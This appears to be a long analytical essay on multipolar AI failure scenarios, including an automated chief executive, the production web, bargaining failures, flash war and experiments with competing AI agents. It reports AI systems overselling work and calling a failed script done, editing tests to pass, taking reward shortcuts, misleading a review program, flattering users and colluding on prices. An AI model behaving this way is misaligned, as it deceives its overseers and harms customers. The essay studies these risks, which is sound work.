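Davidson and Kulveit were arguing about systems between one that faithfully serves people and one that has the goal of taking over. People who agree about what such a system does can still disagree about whether to call it aligned. Critch gave the most detailed example, an automated chief executive, in reply to Christiano's questions about the production web.

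### The automated chief executive

The board used to hold regular "alignment check-ins" with the system, which kept it more faithful to the board's wishes. The board has dropped them to keep up with competitors, although the system warned that its decisions would then match those wishes less closely.

Suppose the company sells building materials. While the meetings continued, the system would have asked the directors before buying a river valley for its gravel, and a director who grew up there might have objected. Now it buys the valley without asking, because the price is good and a rival is interested. The directors review the purchase afterwards and agree that it made sense in the circumstances. They would say the same about each of the next hundred purchases, though by then the company has dug up a lot of land they would rather have left alone.

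Critch calls this system highly but imperfectly aligned. It follows its instruction to go faster, and the board is content with each decision, given what competitors are doing. Christiano called it a central example of misalignment. He thinks developers would get such a system if they made no progress on alignment and put existing machine-learning systems in charge of companies. In his view, a system that takes your property and won't return it when you ask is misaligned, even if daily check-ins would have prevented this.

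Christiano also asked how a firm could lose the aim of benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it has that aim. A company can automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, and still give the proceeds to its owners.

One possible answer is that the machines never aimed to look after shareholders. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, developers tune the software for productive business practices, which may not include that aim. A participant in the discussion added that companies today mostly try to raise the share price, which is different from doing what is good for shareholders. Christiano himself raised the possibility that someone who values production only as a means hands the work to a system that values it for its own sake. Critch suggested that the change could happen inside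 the company. The parts best at making deals are fast and simple, and care less about people than the company as a whole once did. They grow until they run the company, although each thing they do looks good for it at the time.

These answers explain how the aim could disappear, but in each one the software stops working for the shareholders, which is what Christiano meant by misalignment.

Part of the dispute is about words. Critch said he would have called the firms "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to call them misaligned. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, though he thought even a single scale was too simple. They still disagreed about what the system would do. If it would obey directors who came back after two years and told it to stop digging and pay out the money, then the damage so far is largely the result of the board's own instructions, and Critch's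 description seems fair. But the production web ends with people unable to stop the firms, and a system that helped bring that about would fail Christiano's test.

Another participant proposed judging how misaligned a system is by how much work it would take to realign it. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned. If it took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay easy but take too much time in a competitive market.

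The system's warning also matters. Telling the board that decisions will match its wishes less closely is honest, but vague. If the system could foresee that the company would use up the region's drinking water, and mentioned only a general loss of accuracy, it left out the thing that the directors most needed to know. (An adviser that told them about the water might prevent the outcome, as Christiano and Shulman argued.)

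### When small gaps add up

Critch insisted on degrees of alignment because he thinks it unsafe to treat an almost perfectly aligned system as perfectly aligned. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. He meant this as a warning about rounding, not as a model of a company. As a model, it would rest on some strong assumptions.

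One assumption is that every decision starts from the result of the previous one, like a photocopy of a photocopy. This might be true of software that repeatedly rewrites itself, but it isn't true of buying gravel. If each purchase falls 0.01% short of what the board wanted and has no effect on the next, after a million purchases the board still has 99.99% of what it wanted.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects anything. If a review fully restored the system after every thousand decisions, its alignment would never fall below about 90%. In Critch's story, the board has cancelled its reviews, so the assumption holds until the board reinstates them. Critch considered whether a well-aligned system would correct its own remaining faults, but doubted that this would work unless the system started out very close to perfect.

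We could instead read 0.9999 as the chance that a single decision does no serious harm. The tiny result is then the chance that a company makes a million decisions without a harmful one, if failures are independent. That company should expect about a hundred harmful decisions. If all the decisions came from copies of one model with the same flaw, the average could still be a hundred, but in the extreme case there would be a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that no decision was harmful and a 1 in 10,000 chance that every decision was.

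Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a similar problem with research done by AI systems. They imagine ten papers by one AI system, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming. These would be less reassuring than ten independent papers, because they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong. Shared weights and training data make it more likely that the papers contain the same errors.

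So we can't work out from the arithmetic how large a gap is too large. A small gap is dangerous if it carries over from one decision to the next and nobody closes it, or if a single failure can cause a catastrophe. A board could tolerate even a hundred mistakes if it can reverse them.

### Misaligned, but not after power

Davidson describes the middle ground more exactly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the scenario is most distinctive when AI systems are persistently somewhat misaligned. If they were much more misaligned, they would seek power, as in the classic stories, and if they were much better aligned, he doesn't think the scenario would work. A system in between may seek reward for its current task and have no motivation to help people solve alignment. But it doesn't seek power over the world or sabotage people's attempts to oversee it better, and once it has its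 reward, it doesn't collude with other systems or keep covering its tracks. This partial misalignment is a lasting gap between what a system does and what its owner wants, without any goal of taking over.

Greenblatt's account of some recent systems, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, comes close to this. He used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for long and difficult tasks. He reports that they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before finishing. One ran a script to set up some new computers, got error messages, and reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked about it, the model knew that the script had failed. If he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

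Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest, but he doesn't think the models had a coherent hidden goal. He suspects they had learned a mix of habits that scored well in training, where graders could not easily check the harder work. This is mostly one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he gave them unusually hard tasks. Still, it shows what partial misalignment looks like in practice.

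The evidence about flattery is more systematic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

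In one of their experiments, 804 people each read about a dispute and then a single AI response to it. Compared with those who read a critical response, those who read a flattering one thought the person asking for advice was more in the right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends in that person's place. They also rated the response as better and trusted the model more. A model could have this effect with no memory of earlier conversations and no plans for later ones. Because users like flattery, companies have little reason to remove it, so it could last for years without any model trying to preserve it.

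Gaming a task's scoring can be just as short-lived. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models can edit both their solution to a problem and the test that checks it. A model can pass by changing the test, which it does within a single turn. The paper blames structural incentives and a badly chosen measure of success, and distinguishes this behavior from scheming. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 models had chances to take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and took them in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. In 72% of the cases where a model took a shortcut, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treated the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

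These experiments show that a model doesn't need a long-term aim to flatter people or cheat on a test, but they can't prove that a given model has none.

### Would partial misalignment last?

Davidson doubts that it would. Gradual disempowerment takes years, and in that time people could set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If the systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they could produce better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress, until little misalignment remained.

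If the systems made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work while pretending to help, and the scenario would then have a plotter again. Or they might not be motivated to do the work well. Davidson expects people to notice this, because the systems wouldn't be hiding anything. People would then keep trying to improve the systems until they either succeeded or accidentally created one that wanted power. Partial misalignment would be temporary in all of these cases.

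There is already some evidence that AI systems can do this kind of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common faults in small open models, including flattery, deception and gaming a task's scoring. The copies read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. For every fault, their leading method also improved results on a test they had never seen. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours putting together training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

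The automated researchers were not perfectly aligned either. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases, they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals, which is more concealment than Davidson's definition seems to allow. They were still useful, which supports his view that imperfect systems could improve alignment.

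But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or rare and nobody has built a test for it. Some of the worst faults may also appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which makes experiments slow. Alignment could then keep improving but fall behind capability.

Bowkis and colleagues challenge Davidson's assumption that people would notice a failure if no system was hiding it. Much alignment research depends on judgements that have no clear standard, such as how well an honesty test predicts how a system will behave once people rely on it. Human reviewers make systematic mistakes in these judgements. If developers train AI systems to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers are worst at finding, so the research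 could look convincing and be wrong even if no system sabotaged it.

This doesn't necessarily make partial misalignment last. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry that developers will release a scheming system because they believe it is safe. A passage in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar sequence in a fictional company. One of the company's systems, Agent-3, is misaligned but not hostile, and is honest only about things that training can verify. It sincerely tries to align its successor, Agent-4, but fails, partly because it can't tell whether it has succeeded, and Agent-4 turns out to be hostile.

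For the middle state to last, people would have to keep failing to fix their systems without making them much worse. Davidson suggests some ways this could happen. Alignment might become harder as systems grow more capable and their work more complicated, so that even millions of AI researchers couldn't keep up. It might be expensive every time a company used it. Companies might put less and less of their effort into it because customers were happy with systems that flattered them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought lost performance alone could be enough, because developers might know how to align a system but be kept from doing so by competition if the method made the system perform much worse.

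People might even choose to live with partly misaligned systems that honestly pursue some imperfect measure of profit or approval, while institutions watch them closely and limit competition. The participant who asked how hard the check-ins would be called this "Safety via Constant Vigilance". Such an arrangement could end as it did with the automated chief executive, whose board gave it up to save time.

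Greenblatt's forecast suggests that both sides may be partly right. He gave about a 70% chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. He also thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where even human experts often disagree. Working out whether an automated economy still serves people is probably such a task. Davidson's argument therefore seems strong for measurable faults, but much weaker for the ones that matter most in these scenarios.

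### The least that would be enough

Davidson tries to build a scenario on partial misalignment, but it uses more misalignment than it needs. In his story, people have to rely on superintelligent systems that give them a little value and divert the rest, more than 99%, to whatever the systems want. People have learned not to mind, even if a system wants paperclips. Davidson says these systems do not seek power, but they would have lasting final aims, and it is hard to see how they could direct that much of the economy without a great deal of power.

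The production web scenario could happen with much less misalignment. In its early stages, directors and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. This could happen if the software answered questions truthfully but didn't mention problems nobody had asked about, or if it gave no weight to farmland or drinking water and so never looked into them.

A lack of candour can't explain the last stage, because by then everyone knows what the companies are doing. If the directors tell their systems to protect the water and production continues as before, the systems must care too little about what the directors want. If the directors never give that order, the systems would only have to care too little about everyone else.

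The scenarios therefore need at least a shortfall in care or candour that lasts for years, in enough companies to affect the whole economy. It doesn't have to involve a plan. A management system that never takes the water supply into account, and mentions it only if a director asks, could be enough if thousands of companies used similar systems and nobody fixed them in time.

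## Competition and failed bargains in place of a shared goal

If a management system ignored the water supply, its owner could pay someone to fix the system. But the repair would take time or money, and the owner might fall behind rivals who didn't make it. Competition could take the place of a goal in this way. If owners who look after people keep falling behind, people could be pushed out of the economy without any AI system wanting that. How far this can go depends on how quickly those owners fall behind.

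### How quickly a careful owner loses ground

Suppose that everyone earns the same rate of return, *r*, on what they own, and that nobody takes anyone else's property. An owner who reinvests a fraction *s* of their income gets richer at the rate *sr*. If owners reinvest a fraction *S* on average, the economy grows at the rate *Sr*. By the time the economy is *G* times larger, this owner is *G*^(*s*/*S*) times richer. Dividing by *G* gives the fraction of their original share that they still have:

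*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

In the 2021 discussion of the production web, Christiano imagined saving 95% of his income while the average was 99%. He estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, he would still have about 69% of his original share at that point, and would lose half only after the economy had grown about 28 million times larger. Either way, his share would fall slowly relative to economic growth, which was his point, but it might not take many years. An economy that grew by 3% a year would take about 310 years to become 10,000 times larger, while one that doubled every year would take about 13.

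Other assumptions give very different results:

| How the owner differs from the average | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Owner's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests 95% instead of 99% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| Grows 10% slower because people check its decisions | 40% | 4,000 times |
| Reinvests 50% instead of 99% | 1% | 100 times |

Even the owner who keeps only 1% of their share is a hundred times richer than before. They could easily afford food, unless its price had risen as fast as their income. Political and military influence depends more on a country's share of the world's wealth than on its absolute wealth, so a country whose share had fallen by 99% would have reason to worry about its neighbours, even if its citizens were comfortable.

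The 50% case also assumes that the owner's spending keeps rising with their income. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and as well off as they are now would cost little, and that this cost need not rise much as the economy grows. Suppose an owner spends half their income at first, never raises the amount, and competes with owners who reinvest everything. After 10,000-fold growth, they still have about half their original share. If they kept spending half their income, they would have 1% of it.

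Christiano added that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this sort of competition moves the other way. In Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the companies, and low-tax countries might gain in the same way. Christiano thought these gains would come even more slowly and would be tiny compared with what countries take from each other in wars.

Human checks may be a bigger problem than spending, because the delay they cause doesn't necessarily shrink as a company gets richer. A board that needs a week to approve each purchase delays a large company as much as a small one. If the checks made a company grow half as fast as its rivals, it would keep about 1% of its share, the same as if it gave away half its income forever.

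### Can people copy a ruthless strategy?

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. But he thought that early in a transition with many powerful actors, those who cared about little except power could quickly overtake everyone else. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficient business first develops within A. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, for example by building fully automated companies, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer do much about the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up.

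Each advantage is too small for the regulators to notice, but Critch thinks they add up. The arithmetic is plausible, since a company that grows only 10% slower than average ends up with 40% of its share. But he gave no estimate of how much faster the subculture would grow. The AI systems in this version are loyal to their users, who, like the successionists Critch described three years later, don't care much whether humanity survives.

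Christiano asked why these people would win, since someone who cares about human flourishing can also invest for the future and postpone the spending. He had named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI system might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching plan to gain similar influence, and decide later what to do with it. If this is true, people who start with 90% of the world's resources can expect to end up with about 90% of the influence, even if their rivals are ruthless.

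The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

Shulman had made a similar argument about space, where competition could continue for billions of years. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. Each sends out probes that build more probes. These must carry a lot of information for navigation and construction, so an instruction to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to it and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. The Eudaimonians could therefore concentrate on expanding until there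 was nowhere left to settle, and only then use their resources to create happy lives.

The universe's expansion puts most galaxies out of reach, so the race stops long before a trillionth could matter. In an endless universe it eventually would, just as an owner who always saves a smaller fraction than average eventually loses nearly everything. Commenters pointed out that the plan requires a lot of self-control, and that it works only if the Eudaimonians can defend what they have settled using few resources. Space is also an unusually easy case, because a company that waits for its board loses far more than a trillionth.

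Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, had two main objections to strategy-stealing. The first was that people might lose a lot at the outset. Christiano had accepted that AI systems that cared more than people about the distant future might gain a one-time advantage. If people would, after more thought, wish they had cared more about the distant future themselves, then that one loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value.

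Dai also argued that an obedient system is limited by its owner's mistakes, while an unaligned rival is not. An owner who can't understand a subtle strategy may never approve it. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't give instructions like "start a car company", but would ask the system to make money and keep them in control of it, or to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai thought Christiano was relying on two different ideas of obedience, describing narrow tasks like scheduling an appointment when he argued that his systems were safe, and extremely broad instructions when he argued that they could compete.

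Christiano answered that he had always meant what people would want on reflection. The system would also learn from an even more capable AI system, so it would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having. If the training worked, this would deal with the difference in skill. It wouldn't stop people from making bad choices about whom to trust, such as giving their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and Christiano worried about that too. He had meant strategy-stealing as a premise for other arguments, and accepted that the research needed to make it true should have its own name.

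Christiano's advice about the automated chief executive would be to let the company compete at full speed and use the proceeds later. Critch's board does something close to this when it cancels its check-ins. The directors' ability to use the proceeds then depends on the system they left in charge. Competition gives them a reason to stop watching the system, but it doesn't make the system keep the money. Christiano accordingly thought that preserving human values would require very little sacrifice unless aligning a single system turned out to be hard.

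Competition could be much harsher if nobody had any income to spare. Beren Millidge discusses this possibility in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), drawing on Scott Alexander's essay about Moloch. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers might grow until each earned only enough to keep running. Under this Malthusian competition, any value that didn't help a system multiply would disappear. Suppose machines last a year and earn just enough to replace themselves. A group that spent 5% of its income on something else each year would have fewer than half its machines left after 14 years, even if the economy had not grown.

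But those machines would need land and energy, and the crowding would make both more valuable. People who owned land or energy sources could collect high rents and spend the money however they liked. They would be safe from Malthusian competition for as long as they could keep their property, which might not be long if attack was easier than defence. Much of the argument about competition therefore depends on whether rivals can take things from each other by force.

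### Two nearly aligned systems

Rivals can also ruin something they all care about. A participant in the 2021 discussion described two AI systems whose values were nine parts human values and one part control of resources. The systems had been trained to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The only equilibrium was a ruthless contest for resources that made the Earth uninhabitable. The participant asked Critch whether he had this kind of problem in mind.

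Some made-up numbers show how it could work. Each system scores an outcome by adding 0.9 times human welfare to 0.1 times its own resources. It can either hold back or grab. Every grab lowers human welfare by 1. If only one system grabs, it takes 10 units of resources from the other. If both grab, they cancel out and no resources change hands. The table gives one system's score:

| | The other holds back | The other grabs |
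|---|---|---|
| This system holds back | 0 | −1.9 |
| This system grabs | 0.1 | −1.8 |

If the other system holds back, grabbing is slightly better, because 10 units of resources are worth 1 point and the damage to human welfare subtracts only 0.9. If the other system grabs, grabbing is still better by 0.1, because it prevents the loss of those 10 units. Both systems therefore grab, and both end up at −1.8 when they could have had 0. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that all parties like less than one they could have agreed on. The systems have no common plan, and neither wants to harm people, since human welfare is most of what each cares about.

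The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. With these weights, a system grabs resources only if it gains more than 9 units of them for each unit of welfare it destroys. If the systems gave only a hundredth of their weight to resources, that threshold would rise to 99 units. Making a system care less about resources therefore helps, but a large enough prize would still lead it to grab them as long as it gives them any weight, and the resources at stake in a transition to advanced AI could be very large.

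It also matters whether the systems meet again. Suppose each holds back until the other grabs, and from then on grabs every time. A system that grabs first gains 0.1 once and loses 1.8 in every later round, so holding back is the better choice if each round has more than a 1 in 19 chance of leading to another. The two systems should therefore be able to avoid conflict easily if each can see what the other is doing and survive a first attack. The danger is greatest when one system can grab without the other noticing or being able to respond.

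The participant who proposed the example also had doubts about it. A system designed to do what people would approve of wouldn't play a Nash equilibrium that people hated. Its bargaining skill should also improve with its other abilities, so a very capable system would be unlikely to miss an obvious deal. Systems that bargained badly might not stay powerful for long, because they might attack each other early on, leaving both crippled or one in charge.

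The numbers stay the same if the systems care about their owners' resources instead of their own. Each owner now cares mostly about human welfare and a little about being richer than the other owner, and each has a perfectly loyal system. The systems still grab, and both owners get −1.8, so rivalry between people produces the same result that partial misalignment did before. The owners could ask their systems to negotiate. One participant in the discussion expected several automated chief executives to see the problem independently, propose a solution to their boards and then approach the other companies, which would be looking for the same thing.

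Critch doubted that this would happen by default, partly because he expected companies to start using an AI system once it was reliable enough to benefit its own stakeholders, a much lower standard than being reliable enough for a cooperative world economy. Both of the loyal systems in the example would pass a test of whether they served their owners. Critch also thought that AI makes coordination a different kind of problem, and that new technology could help solve it. He mentioned smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as an early example of a technical idea changing how people cooperate.

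Christiano thought that coordination between reasonably well-aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination between people. He preferred work that would help existing people and institutions cooperate. The example gives some support to both of them. Nothing in it is specific to AI, and the same numbers could describe two fishing fleets. But with these numbers, a contract that automatically fined a system more than 0.1 for grabbing would solve the problem, as long as someone could reliably detect the grab.

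### A war between well-meaning sides

The flash war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is an example of the same problem outside the market. A false alarm sets off the war, though neither side's system has war as a goal. Each system's only task is to deter an attack, and its government fully approves of that task.

War destroys things, so some settlement is usually better for both sides than fighting. Suppose two countries disagree about territory worth 100. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 10. A can expect 50 from a war and B 30, so both would be better off with any division that gave A between 50 and 70. Now suppose A secretly develops an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 85%. A now expects 75 from a war and won't accept less, but B, which still believes the old odds,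 won't offer more than 70. To convince B, A might have to reveal how its system works, and B could then learn to defend itself.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists this kind of private information as one way rapid AI progress could lead to nuclear war. Another is the commitment problem, in which a country that is quickly getting stronger can't convincingly promise not to demand more next year, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The post also covers irrational decisions, leaders whose interests differ from their people's, and national pride.

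Private information also matters in the version of the flash war where everyone acts in good faith, because neither side is ever sure how determined the other is. Once the fighting starts, the officials may still be able to take back control, but they think the AI systems are better at war than humans, and that any interruption could leave their side at a decisive disadvantage. So they let the fighting continue until everyone is dead or civilisation can't recover.

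Shulman, who doubted that officials would hand over so much to such poor forecasters, agreed that bargaining could break down and destroy both sides. But he thought this shouldn't come as a surprise on average, because good AI advisers would give accurate odds of it. Suppose each side's detection system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. A competent adviser could work this out, and the officials could then choose a slower and safer system. But they might accept the 10% if they thought that giving up automatic retaliation would invite an attack, so even with accurate forecasts, both sides could knowingly take a risk that led to war.

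How likely officials are to trust a poor system depends partly on the officials themselves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In military settings, this could lead to misjudgments and unintended conflict. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, expects time pressure to make commanders increasingly defer to machines. It argues that unless every side has a way to stop escalation, keeping people involved may only delay it, and might make it worse by adding confusion. These are good reasons to doubt that human officers would be a reliable safeguard, but they don't show that a government would give up its power to stop a war.

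In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Luisa Rodriguez recalls the incident in introducing an interview with Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who asks how anyone could end a war happening at superhuman speed. The officers in Critch's story follow their instructions, but Petrov's case suggests that who has the job can matter a great deal, at least if they have a few minutes to think.

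Another participant in the discussion found hope in the many nuclear near misses. If the world has come close to nuclear war so often without having one, a strong force may be preventing it. That force could be leaders' fear of annihilation or the good sense of people like Petrov, and automation would remove only the second.

Critch thought a slow war might give people more chances to make peace, but he didn't think it would be safe. Two sides could reluctantly build more and more lethal robots to target each other's citizens and leaders, with casualties rising every year until nobody was left. Officials would have plenty of time to notice what was happening, but they would struggle to find terms that both sides trusted, which is an ordinary human bargaining failure.

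### Do production systems cooperate with each other?

In the scenarios so far, harm comes from systems or countries failing to make a deal, but Critch's account of the production web also requires some deals to succeed. He argued that companies would find it easy to bargain over simple objectives, such as producing more, and hard to bargain over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. The parts of rival societies that manage production would therefore work well together and eventually overwhelm the societies they belonged to. Each part would be doing what its own society wanted at the time, which was to keep up with the competition.

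He connected this with Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members all have the same values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate more easily, and that AI could increase this advantage. Companies that trusted each other completely could share inventions and infrastructure, and sell to each other at cost.

Christiano didn't see why the companies in the production web would behave that way. He asked for a single concrete example and sketched a possible one. Suppose the United States and China both have companies that make widgets. Critch seems to claim that the two widget industries cooperate better than the two countries do, perhaps by sharing what they know about making widgets. But an American company that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the company that shared. The United States would also want its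 companies to sell their methods for a good price.

This is a serious problem for Critch. If the companies valued production for its own sake, no matter who did it, they would have a reason to share everything. But then they would have a lasting final goal in common, which competition was supposed to make unnecessary. If instead each company cares only about its own profit, it has the same trouble trusting its rivals as anyone else.

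Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would benefit. A situation well known to economists gives a rough example. Suppose one company makes all the steel and another makes all the robots, with one tonne of steel in each robot. For simplicity, production costs nothing, and the number of robots that customers buy is 12 minus the price in dollars. If each company sets its own price to maximize its profit, steel sells for $6 and robots for $9. Customers buy three robots, and the steelmaker earns $18 and the robot maker $9. Suppose instead that the steelmaker supplies the steel free in return for a fixed fee of $22. The robot maker then earns the most by charging $6. Customers buy six robots, and the steelmaker earns $22 and the robot maker $14.

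Production has doubled and both companies are richer, although neither cares about the other. If making robots pollutes a river, the pollution has doubled too. The companies only had to agree on a price and a fee to double production. To protect the river, they would have to agree with the town and every other company that used the river on how to measure the damage and who should pay for it. So Critch seems right that it can be much easier to reach bargains about production than about the damage it causes.

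In this example, though, production-minded companies have no advantage over companies that serve their owners. Both sets of owners are better off, and systems completely loyal to them would have signed the same contract. The owners lose only if they depend on the river themselves and enough other companies make similar deals. Each owner then gains from their own company's contract and suffers from everyone else's, much like the two systems that kept grabbing. Critch can explain the damage through this rivalry over shared resources, without assuming that producers are especially good at cooperating.

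## What experiments with competing and cooperating AI agents show

An example with made-up numbers can show that this kind of rivalry is possible, but not that AI systems would behave this way. Researchers have started to test whether they would by putting AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) into small markets, shops and teams. The results are evidence about whether a group of agents can do harm that nobody told any of them to do, when none of them has a lasting aim.

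When such harm appears, it could have at least three causes. The instruction may have encouraged it indirectly, since an agent told to earn as much as possible may cheat if cheating earns more. Developers may have further trained the model towards a reward that harmful conduct happens to earn. Or the harm may come from interaction between agents that behave well on their own. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change the instruction's wording, the training or the other agents present, and keep everything else the same. Most of the experiments do this for only one of the three.

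### Prices that nobody agreed on

The steel and robot companies signed a contract, but firms can also keep prices high without any agreement, if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their prices too. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't send messages, and their instructions to maximise long-run profit didn't mention cooperation.

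At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents quickly settled above the competitive price, and under one version of the instructions their profits came close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with those instructions in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, the average price was 1.79, and the firms captured about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

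GPT-4's prices depended partly on how its instructions were worded. One version repeated that profit came first, while another pointed out that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. GPT-4's average price was lower with the second version, at about 1.69, but still well above 1.47. Fish and colleagues then told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make retaliation matter less, and the average price hardly changed. Every version asked for as much profit as possible, so we can't tell what agents with a more modest instruction would have done.

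Between rounds, the agents kept only a table of results and some notes they wrote for themselves. To test why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the game again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Part of the strategy was therefore in the notes, much as the earlier contract-writing model's steady profit-seeking was in its charter. The agents had to pursue profit throughout the game, but they received the instruction to do so every round.

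Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used four firms in the game and varied which models ran them. All the models got the same instructions, and Lee used each AI company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Lee ran each type of market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Who runs the four firms | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
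|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The instruction can't explain these differences, because it never changed. They probably come from the models' training, though Lee didn't vary that either. The differences also count against calling this market an agent-agnostic process in Critch's sense, since the result depended heavily on which models filled the roles. For example, two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling on a price.

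The GPT markets are the clearest case of harm from interaction. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Customers paid more than a cartel would have charged, and the firms earned less on average than under ordinary competition. The agents' notes contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay near their rivals, so the market followed whichever firm had moved last. It is hard to see an aim behind this outcome. But it may be more typical of very small models than of AI in general, and an owner who looked at the accounts would have a good reason to step in.

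Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is good evidence that the increase came from interaction, and the software was much simpler than a language model.

These experiments support part of Critch's argument, that systems with simple commercial objectives can easily reach arrangements that hurt outsiders. The systems can do this without communicating. But they still serve their owners well, because the owners profit at customers' expense when prices stay near the monopoly level.

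### Shops run by AI

An agent that runs a shop has more ways to misbehave than one that sets a price. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. The prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included an instruction to generate profits by stocking popular products and a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money. In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set business targets. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

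An AI manager that sets targets for an AI shopkeeper is a small version of the production web's first step. Anthropic changed other things about the shop when it added the manager, so the manager may not have caused the improvement. The shop's main fault was that the model, though told to make a profit, gave it away to customers who asked. This failed the owner, but it isn't the kind of failure that leads towards the production web.

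Later models behaved less generously in a simulated shop. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) says in the talk *Vending-Bench* that nobody prompts the agents to collude or deceive. But the instruction does push them toward such behavior. The technology blog AIport quotes the Vending-Bench 2 prompt as "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

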